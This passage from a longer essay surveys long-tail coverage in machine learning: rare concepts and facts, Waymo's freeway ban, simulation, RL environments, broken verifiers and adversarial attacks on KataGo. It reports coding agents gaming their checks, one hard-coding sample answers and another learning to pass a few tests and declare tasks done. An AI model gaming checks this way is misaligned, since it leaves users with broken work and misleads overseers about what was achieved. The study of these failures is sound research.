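Some real distributions have even heavier tails. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured α of 1.23 for how often 65,026 academic concepts occur in scholarly work.

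| α | Fall in missing mass from ten times the data | Data needed to cut missing mass tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 54% | 1,000 times |
| 1.23 | 35% | About 220,000 times |

The last row can't hold indefinitely, because a list of concepts is finite, but the amount of data needed for the next improvement rises steeply long before every concept is covered.

One example of a kind is also rarely enough. If a network needs 100 examples of a kind to handle it reliably, the log of 10,000 obstructions covers only kinds that make up at least 1% of obstructions. When α is 1.5, more than a fifth of all obstructions belong to rarer kinds. A developer might have to count all of these towards δ in the density-ratio bound, not just the missing mass.

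### Rare pictures and rare facts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how many examples image models need. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted how often each occurred in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate tagging program found it in the picture.

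Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples of that concept. Going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 therefore improved performance about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but required a hundred times as many additional images. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

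More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare, and mostly the same ones were rare in datasets collected in different ways, so another crawl of the web would mostly repeat the existing gaps. Udandarao and colleagues also gathered new photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

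Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize, since a wormsnake is easy to confuse with other snakes. The study mostly compared different concepts rather than adding examples of any one of them. A developer who collected more examples of wormsnakes might therefore do better than the logarithmic curve suggests.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar pattern for facts. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

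People given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference.

### What larger models and retrieval change

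Larger models know more rare facts, but the improvement requires very large increases in size. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 10¹⁵. Both figures are thousands of times larger than the largest model they tested, so neither is a reliable forecast.

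Smith and colleagues have more recent data. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Size and frequency enter as separate terms, so a larger model lifts the whole curve without changing its slope inside the formula. By this fit, a model ten times larger can make up for a topic being about 1,600 times rarer. The formula explains only 60% of the variation, however, and S is a stand-in for training data that the researchers couldn't inspect.

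The score gap between common and rare topics can close once the common ones approach the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. But each score is based on ten references, and the model's scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with S. The gap between common and rare topics may therefore already be smaller than these two scores suggest.

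Better training methods don't seem to have reduced the number of parameters models need to store facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, to within the margin of error. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the model size needed for a given score on reasoning tests halves every three and a half months.

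Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened. At the most obscure level, the leading models answered only 22% to 28% of questions correctly, some of them by guessing. Rare situations may therefore be much easier to cover than rare facts, if general skills are enough to handle those situations. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) agree that scaling has raised average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

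Adding data without adding computation has a similar effect with images. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 10 billion and 100 billion image–text pairs. The larger set reduced one model's error on ImageNet only from 25.6% to 24.9%, but it raised another model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% at guessing which country or region a household photograph came from. Judged by ImageNet alone, the extra 90 billion pairs would have seemed to add little.

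Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, narrows the accuracy gap between rare and common questions. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, rare questions were no longer harder than common ones. With an ordinary search program that fetched three paragraphs, accuracy still rose most on the rare questions, although the program was slightly worse at finding rare material. The documents must then cover the rare cases instead of the model, so someone must have written the fact down. The system also needs time to look it up, which a car at motorway speed may not have.

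### Why rare examples have to be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a model can hardly be accurate on long-tailed data without memorising individual rare examples. By his definition, a model memorises an example if it predicts the example's label after training on it, but probably wouldn't after training on the same data without it.

In the log, 440 kinds of obstruction occur only once, and some of them will turn up again. By an extension of the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next case belongs to one of these kinds is about twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by the number of cases in the log. With α at 1.5, about 73 kinds would occur twice, so the probability is 2 × 73/10,000, or about 1.5%. A learner that dismisses one-off examples as noise could lose up to 1.5 points of accuracy, on top of its losses on the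 4.4% of cases that belong to kinds absent from the log.

Training can't distinguish the one-off examples that will be useful from those that won't. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that during training a mislabelled example looks just like a valid example of a rare kind. A model that memorises the valid ones will therefore also memorise mistakes, and possibly private details.

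Feldman assumes that the right answer for a rare case can't be inferred from the other training examples. If a network can generalise from loose cows to a loose horse, it doesn't need to memorise the horse. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how far such theories extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) explores the more hopeful possibility that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle cases it has never seen.

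### Driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven far enough without human drivers for its safety record to be informative. The distance needed depends on how rare the failure is. If an event happens at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−rm), which drops to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A fleet therefore has to drive about 3/r miles without the event to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below *r*.

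American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars match this rate would take 300 million miles without a death. Showing that they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, enough for the difference, about 40 deaths instead of 50, to stand out from chance. Software updates complicate the count, since the early miles would have been driven by an older version of the software.

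Injury crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo estimates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The company puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be chance.

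The result depends on how Waymo chose its human benchmark. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami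 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept operating on city streets. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a certain kind of freeway closure, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. In 271 million miles, the fleet would drive about 2,700 miles through such closures and have about one injury crash there. That would change the overall reduction by a tenth of a percentage point. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone doesn't affect the figure.

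An average like this is the right number for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver for an ordinary trip, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a road worker inside a closure. Rare scenes also come up often for a fleet. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles, so a scene that most people meet once in a lifetime of driving would have come up about 400 times in 271 million miles. Cars that run the same software may get it wrong in the same way each time.

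The incidents show that a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still fail repeatedly in an uncommon kind of scene. They don't prove that a shortage of training data was to blame, because construction zones are unlikely to be new to the fleet after 271 million miles, and a fault in the maps or the planning software could have the same result. Staying off freeways is itself a remedy for poor coverage, because it narrows the distribution the cars face to one they can handle.

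### How much data is left

A car company can always collect more data by driving more, but the stock of human writing is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of repeating data. Based on trends at the time, the paper projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

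The full stock of public text is only ten times what a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has already seen. By the power-law calculation, ten times as much data of the same kind would cut the missing mass by 54% if α is 1.5, and by 35% if it is 1.23. The remaining public text could therefore help a good deal, but much of the tail would still be missing.

Developers can cover rare cases better by choosing which data to add than by collecting more at random. Wang and colleagues took seven languages that each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of their data, including Telugu and Maori, and raised each to 1%. Results for rare languages improved significantly, with little harm to common ones. They also found that the usual filters for low-quality images disproportionately remove images from less represented cultures, so a developer who filters to raise average quality may also be removing rare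 cases.

Targeted collection also requires less additional data. If α is 1.5, a developer who collects at random needs 1,000 times as much data to cut the uncovered share tenfold. A developer who orders examples of each kind directly needs to cover 100 times as many kinds. That is still expensive if experts have to write the examples. Suppose each kind needs 100 examples, and each example takes an hour at $100 an hour. Covering the 1,000 most common kinds would cost $10 million and leave 2.4% of cases uncovered. Covering the 100,000 most common would cost $1 billion and leave 0.24% uncovered.

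Spending on that scale is plausible. Chollet estimates that more than 25,000 people work full time on correcting model answers. If each earns $40,000, their wages total over $1 billion a year. Transfer between kinds would lower the cost, as photographs did for drawings, and so would simulated examples. But whoever orders the examples has to know that a kind exists, and people are most likely to overlook the rarest kinds.

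## Building coverage with simulators, synthetic data and training environments

Developers can use simulators to create rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. A simulator can produce any number of scenes with a loose horse on a motorway, and each scene comes with correct labels because a program generated it. But simulated scenes differ from real ones in details such as light that is too clean and objects that slide slightly wrongly, so a network trained in a simulator faces a distribution shift when it is used in the real world.

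### Making reality one more variation

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator so widely that the real world looks like one more sample from it. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm, even when other objects cluttered the scene or partly hid the target, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter.

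*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers usually apply the method to robot control:

1. They build a simulator of the robot and its task, then calibrate it against measurements of the real machine.
2. They choose properties to vary, such as lighting, friction and weight, with ranges wide enough to include the real values.
3. They draw new values at random for each simulated run and train the controller to do well on average across them.
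4. They give the controller a memory, so that it can adjust to the conditions it finds itself in.
5. They run it on the real robot without further training.

Suppose *x* is what matters in a scene, such as the position of a block, and *e* is what doesn't, such as its texture. The network receives an observation o(x, e) and predicts an answer *y*. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes training as minimising the average of l(o(x, e), y) over random *x* and *e*, where *l* is the loss on one example. If *y* doesn't depend on *e*, the network does best by ignoring *e*. For example, if a simulator puts cows on grass, sand and purple stripes equally often, the training data contains no link between cows and grass for the network to learn.

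The density-ratio bound gives little reason to expect this to work. If engineers vary ten properties independently, each over a range three times as wide as the real variation, only one simulated scene in 59,000 (3¹⁰) has realistic values for all ten. *C* is then about 59,000. The method depends on the network learning to ignore the irrelevant properties and adjust to the others. A controller can't ignore friction, for instance, but one with memory can tell from the first few movements how slippery an object is.

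In the best-known case, OpenAI trained a controller in a randomised simulation in 2018 to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand to one requested position after another. On the real hand, it reached a median of 13 positions in a row, out of a maximum of 50. A controller trained without randomisation had a median of zero. In 2019, a successor manipulated a Rubik's cube with one hand, while a conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn. The successor finished 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest.

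The 2019 project used *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts with one fixed simulation and widens the ranges as the controller improves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes a method that repeatedly adjusts the ranges until the robot behaves similarly in simulation and reality. The Rubik's cube controller kept working, if less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two fingers together, neither of which had occurred in training. Training on wide variation had therefore given it some ability to adjust to new conditions, as it did for the transformers of Goddard and colleagues. But the project took about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train one hand to manipulate one toy.

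### How many levels a game needs

Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels that OpenAI released in 2019, measures how much variety an agent needs to cope with new situations. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels drawn from the full range. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap.

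The new levels came from the same generator, so this is ordinary generalisation, the mildest of the four senses of "unseen". An agent that has mastered 10,000 levels of one game has not practised the other fifteen games, and it may have learned a goal the designers did not intend.

### Where simulation stops working

Randomisation requires a list of things to vary and a simulator that can vary them. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how much harder some tasks are to simulate than others. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, collecting what it called years of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to simulate because the hammer, unlike a floor, shifts with every blow. A small error in the simulated forces can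 teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer. Nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine well enough to train on, and people are even harder to simulate.

Lee thinks this *simulation-to-reality gap* also explains why AI has advanced so unevenly in office work. The rules of Go are exact, so the program AlphaZero could become superhuman by playing against itself. Programming languages also have exact rules, as does mathematics written in the proof language Lean, which helped models produce the proofs of 2026. Most professional work involves other people, so Lee doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in professions such as law and sales in 2027 or 2028.

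His account of programming needs a qualification. Python runs the same way in training as in use, but an agent can write code that runs without errors and still doesn't do what the customer wanted. Some of the gap between training and use therefore remains even in programming, the field that suits simulation best.

### Environments for language models

The language-model counterpart of a robot simulator is a *training environment*, a simulated or software task with automatic scoring. An environment for a coding agent might contain an isolated computer, some files, an instruction and a *verifier*, a program that checks the result. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, discussed these environments with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. From what he hears, every company has teams producing new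 ones. He suspects that they often take their ideas from public benchmarks, because they want good scores when a model comes out.

Laboratories also buy environments from outside suppliers. One supplier, Mechanize, argued in a 2025 essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, that laboratories were training on too few kinds of task, and that thousands of varied environments could produce the kind of broad ability that GPT-3 gained from vast amounts of text. One of its proposals was to have models recreate existing software from a detailed specification, because the copy can be tested against the original.

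In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes this business as building superintelligence "one patch at a time". As he summarises Mechanize's method, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills learned by reinforcement learning don't generalise far, since laboratories would otherwise not need to buy them individually. He acknowledges that he may be mischaracterising the method.

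A large laboratory could afford to build 100,000 environments. If an engineer builds one a week, the work would take about 2,000 engineer-years, or $600 million at $300,000 per engineer per year. If each environment fixed one kind of case and α were 1.5, as in the earlier example, covering the 100,000 most common kinds would leave only 0.24% of cases uncovered. But someone has to observe a failure before patching it, and the next model or customer may bring different failures. The investment looks much better if each environment also improves tasks it wasn't built for, as Mechanize hopes.

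Many tasks also don't fit into an environment at all. Patel argued in June 2026 that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. The mathematics of a common training method, GRPO, shows why repetition matters. The model attempts one task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage* of

A = (r − r̄)/σ

where *r* is its score, r̄ is the average score of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A group in which every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, teaches the model nothing. All eight attempts have to start from the same point. A sales call ends in a checkable result, but nobody can ring the same customer eight times without the customer remembering the earlier calls.

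Reed adds that text about a task is often a poor substitute for records of people doing it. Software is unusual because the web contains the code itself, while for most other jobs it offers advice and commentary. He compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also argues that some of the missing data can't exist until a product reaches the market, because customers haven't yet made the choices that would reveal what they want. More efficient learning wouldn't supply these data. He calls part of this argument a guess, and it applies to simulating everything in a data centre, not to collecting the data through use.

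### When the scoring is wrong

A flawed verifier can do more harm than a missing environment, because it rewards the wrong behaviour. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 environments for agents that use the command line. They had a language model check each environment for known faults, such as a weak verifier or a test that doesn't match the instructions. The model found at least one fault in over 60% of the environments, though the researchers warn that it missed some faults and reported others that weren't there.

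Benchmarks use the same kind of automatic tests and have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited another benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones included a test that depended on a name or file path the task never stated and an agent could not infer. Failing such a test isn't evidence of poor generalisation, and an agent may pass it only because it remembers the original project.

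Yao and colleagues also saw how bad scoring can harm training. In an early experiment on a different, unfiltered set of environments, they gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Scores rose in training and on held-out tasks from the same source, but fell on outside benchmarks. The agent had apparently learned to pass a few tests and then declare the task finished. When they repeated the experiment with a starting model trained on a broader range of worked examples, scores on the outside benchmarks rose instead.

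### Breadth against volume

DIVE is a method for producing varied tasks that are certain to have an answer. A generator that writes the question first will often ask for something that the available tools can't find. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, reversed the order:

1. They picked a topic, such as a particular drug, and between 15 and 50 tools from a pool of 373. The pool covered finance, medicine, biology and academic research, plus general tools such as web search.
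2. A language model used the tools to investigate the topic, and the system recorded the results.
3. A model then wrote a question that those results answer. The system ran the second and third steps three times, making the question harder each time.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on worked solutions to such tasks and varied either the number of domains or the number of examples. The last column shows the average of ten scores on tests outside the training tasks.

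| Domains of the training tools | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 12,000 | 21.9% |
| Finance | 48,000 | 27.0% |
| Finance, medicine, biology, academic research | 12,000 | 29.9% |
| Finance, medicine, biology, academic research | 48,000 | 31.8% |
| Web search and browsing only | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| Web search and browsing only | 48,000 | 22.7% |

With the total fixed at 12,000 training tasks, going from one domain to four added 8 points. Quadrupling the finance data added about 5 points, and quadrupling the web-research data added about 1. Narrow training also lowered the model's score on a test that involves working with medical records, from 38.4% before training to 22.9% after training on 12,000 web-research tasks.

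The comparison has two weaknesses. Every run lasted 300 training steps, which is 19,200 examples at the batch size Chen and colleagues give for their main model, so unless they packed several examples together, the runs on larger sets can't have used all their data. Sample questions from three of the benchmarks also guided the form of the training tasks, which is mild domain contamination. Without those three benchmarks, training on 12,000 examples from four domains still scored higher than training on 48,000 from finance, at 31.8% versus 28.8%.

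Coverage also explains part of the gain, since the medical score rose when medical tools were added to the training data. But scores on general web research tests rose at the same time, although no web research had been added. On software repair, which none of the training domains covered, the four-domain model scored 12.5%, compared with 10.8% for the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning improved the scores further, by an average of 4.6 points with one domain, 3.5 with two, 4.4 with three and 5.6 with four. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the benefit of diversity. The gains are too uneven to show this clearly, and the amount of training data grew with the number of domains.

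### Fewer environments, better scoring

Yao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. Their recipe, River, discards TMax environments that appear faulty, then those that a strong model fails twice. This left about 3,500 environments, under 30% of the original set. For models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gains from reinforcement learning on this subset were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than the gains from training on the full set. For example, if training on the full set added 5 points, a gain 106% larger would be 10.3 points.

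They then varied how many domains the filtered set covered and tested on about 300 held-out tasks from the same collection. The starting model solved 32.3%. Training on all eight domains raised this to 53.9%, and training on four raised it to 53.6%. Training on only two, debugging and system administration, still raised it to 49.2%. The two-domain model also improved from 45.5% to 57.6% on numerical tasks, although it had trained on none. Since all the tasks came from one synthetic collection, the untrained domains may have been more similar to the trained ones than their names suggest.

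Yao and colleagues explain this by dividing an agent's ability into skills, such as writing a valid search command, and behaviours, such as inspecting files before changing them. In their account, pretraining and worked examples supply the skills, while reinforcement learning mostly shapes the behaviours, which carry over between domains. An agent's behaviours during a task were a much better predictor of success than the skills it used. But a behaviour that predicts success may not cause it. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, yet rewarding them for checking brought no overall gain. Penalising them for repeating nearly identical commands did help.

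River and DIVE conflict less than their headlines suggest. DIVE's cleanest result concerns worked examples, the training stage that supplies skills, and River also needed breadth at that stage. Two starting models trained on the same number of worked examples, one on a narrow set and the other on a varied set, did about equally well at first, but the one trained on the varied set was clearly better after reinforcement learning. It therefore seems that skills need broad coverage, while good habits can come from fewer domains if the scoring is sound. Both experiments used small models, and River's 8-billion-parameter model solved only 9.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, so it is uncertain whether leading models follow the same pattern.

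### What carries over from mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming have the most reliable verifiers, so developers would save a lot of work if training on them also improved models in other fields. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning, and most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little in other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance in other fields, but training it to imitate worked solutions often made that performance worse.

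Which fields benefit also depends on what pretraining covered. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems from six fields. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, which are all common in pretraining data, when trained on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on problems from the same field. This fits Yao and colleagues' account, since better habits can organise the skills a model already has but can't supply the ones it lacks.

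All six fields have answers a program can check, so these results don't show whether training on mathematics improves negotiation or management. The studies also predate the models of 2026, which were trained with far more reinforcement learning.

### Good on the examples, poor on the job

Coding agents can overfit their work to the cases they see, much as developers can overfit a model to benchmarks. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. Each builder got written requirements and two sample cases. The researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the requirements that the samples left out. Eleven finished agents that had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had the answers to both samples hard-coded.

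This gap reflects more than distribution shift. Across all the products built from scratch, 58% of the hidden runs that Wang and colleagues traced failed basic validity checks, usually because the program crashed or ran out of time. They repeated the experiment with more time per case and a stricter requirement for how the product ran. The gap remained, with an average of 70.3 on the samples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

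Tasks that involved improving an existing agent give cleaner evidence, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. One builder sorted tasks by keyword and wrote a set procedure for each visible category. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones.

More samples helped only up to a point. On two of the jobs, products built without samples averaged 0 and 4.2. Those built with two samples averaged 34.3 and 33.5, but those built with four averaged 33.2 and 15.2. The builders already had the full requirements in writing, so the problem was that they didn't routinely test against all of them.

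The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol and older or smaller models, but no version of GPT-6 or Claude. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested newer models on 100 tasks, each written by a practising engineer and requiring a change to a large codebase. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, although Pigott had chosen the tasks for their difficulty. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts. Changing an existing program differs from building an agent, so the higher scores don't show that newer models have overcome the AgentSWE problem. The projects were also open-source, so the models may have trained on their code, even if the tasks were new to them.

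### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this is a more fundamental problem than any shortage of environments. He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever argued that models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more.

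People may need only 100 hours because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argues, they must have a better way of learning in general.

But people do badly far from their experience too. Reed expects a law-firm partner in her fifties to outperform a trainee, and describes preparing for weeks for a complicated board game and seeing his plans fail within minutes. Sutskever himself observes that hunger, which evolved under scarcity, guides people poorly where food is abundant. He also says that each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. These examples weaken the idea that people handle anything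 new at the first attempt, but they don't refute Sutskever's main claim that people need much less practice to become good.

Since Sutskever said this in November 2025, models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows. This is evidence against his claim that models generalize "dramatically worse" than people, at least for short games that respond to every move. It is not decisive, because the two students in his example both did well in the competition but differed in how much practice they had needed, which ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure.

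Even a system that learned as well as a person would need some time to learn each new job. Sutskever imagines releasing a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one. Patel guesses that a new recruit at SSI takes about six months to become productive.

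## Situations that cannot be sampled in advance

Developers have to collect or generate training data before a model needs it, and sometimes they can't. An opponent may search for cases the data missed. The world may change after training ends. And some situations, such as a real opportunity for an agent to do irreversible harm, are too dangerous to stage and hard to fake convincingly.

### Opponents who search for the gaps

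In the game of Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, is far stronger than any human. It learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Go should suit the coverage approach unusually well, because the rules are exact and developers can generate as many games as they can pay for.

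Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an *adversary*, a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

1. They kept KataGo's weights fixed, so it could not learn from its defeats.
2. The adversary started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
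3. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

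KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that the network counts the empty points around a group by passing running totals from stone to stone. This would work for a group with branches, but in a ring the totals could keep circulating and count the same points several times. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the mistake rarely led to a loss in self-play.

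Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was Wu's existing practice of starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional design, which passes information only between neighbouring points.

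The positions Wu added stopped the original adversary from winning any games. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defence. The table also includes the 27% result from their own summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024).

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
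| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| More added positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
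| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more resources, and one of the new attacks almost stopped working when the defender searched further. But none of the defences held against every new adversary. The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu listed about ten properties that change how a player should handle a ring, such as its size and whether the group inside it can survive. Even if each property had only two values, there would be about 1,000 kinds of ring. The defender has to handle all of them, because an adversary needs only one that the defender gets wrong.

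In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program, if researchers can find attacks using less computation.

### Why a good average does not limit the worst case

If vulnerable rings occur in 0.1% of ordinary games, a program that loses all of those games still has excellent average results. But an opponent who can force a ring in every game will always beat it, just as the model in the earlier example could fail an accountant who asked only about one country's tax law.

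An average error rules out complete failure in one kind of situation only if the error is smaller than that situation's share of the training distribution. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no achievable average error is small enough to rule out complete failure in each of them.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently fell short of that ideal. The attacks also depended on unlimited queries to KataGo's network. A developer can restrict such access to a commercial model, which makes the flaws harder to find but does not remove them.

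### Changes after training

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, measured its effect on a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than five million patients. The model estimates each patient's risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. It is a logistic regression, much simpler than a neural network, but like a neural network it was fitted to past records, in this case from 2016.

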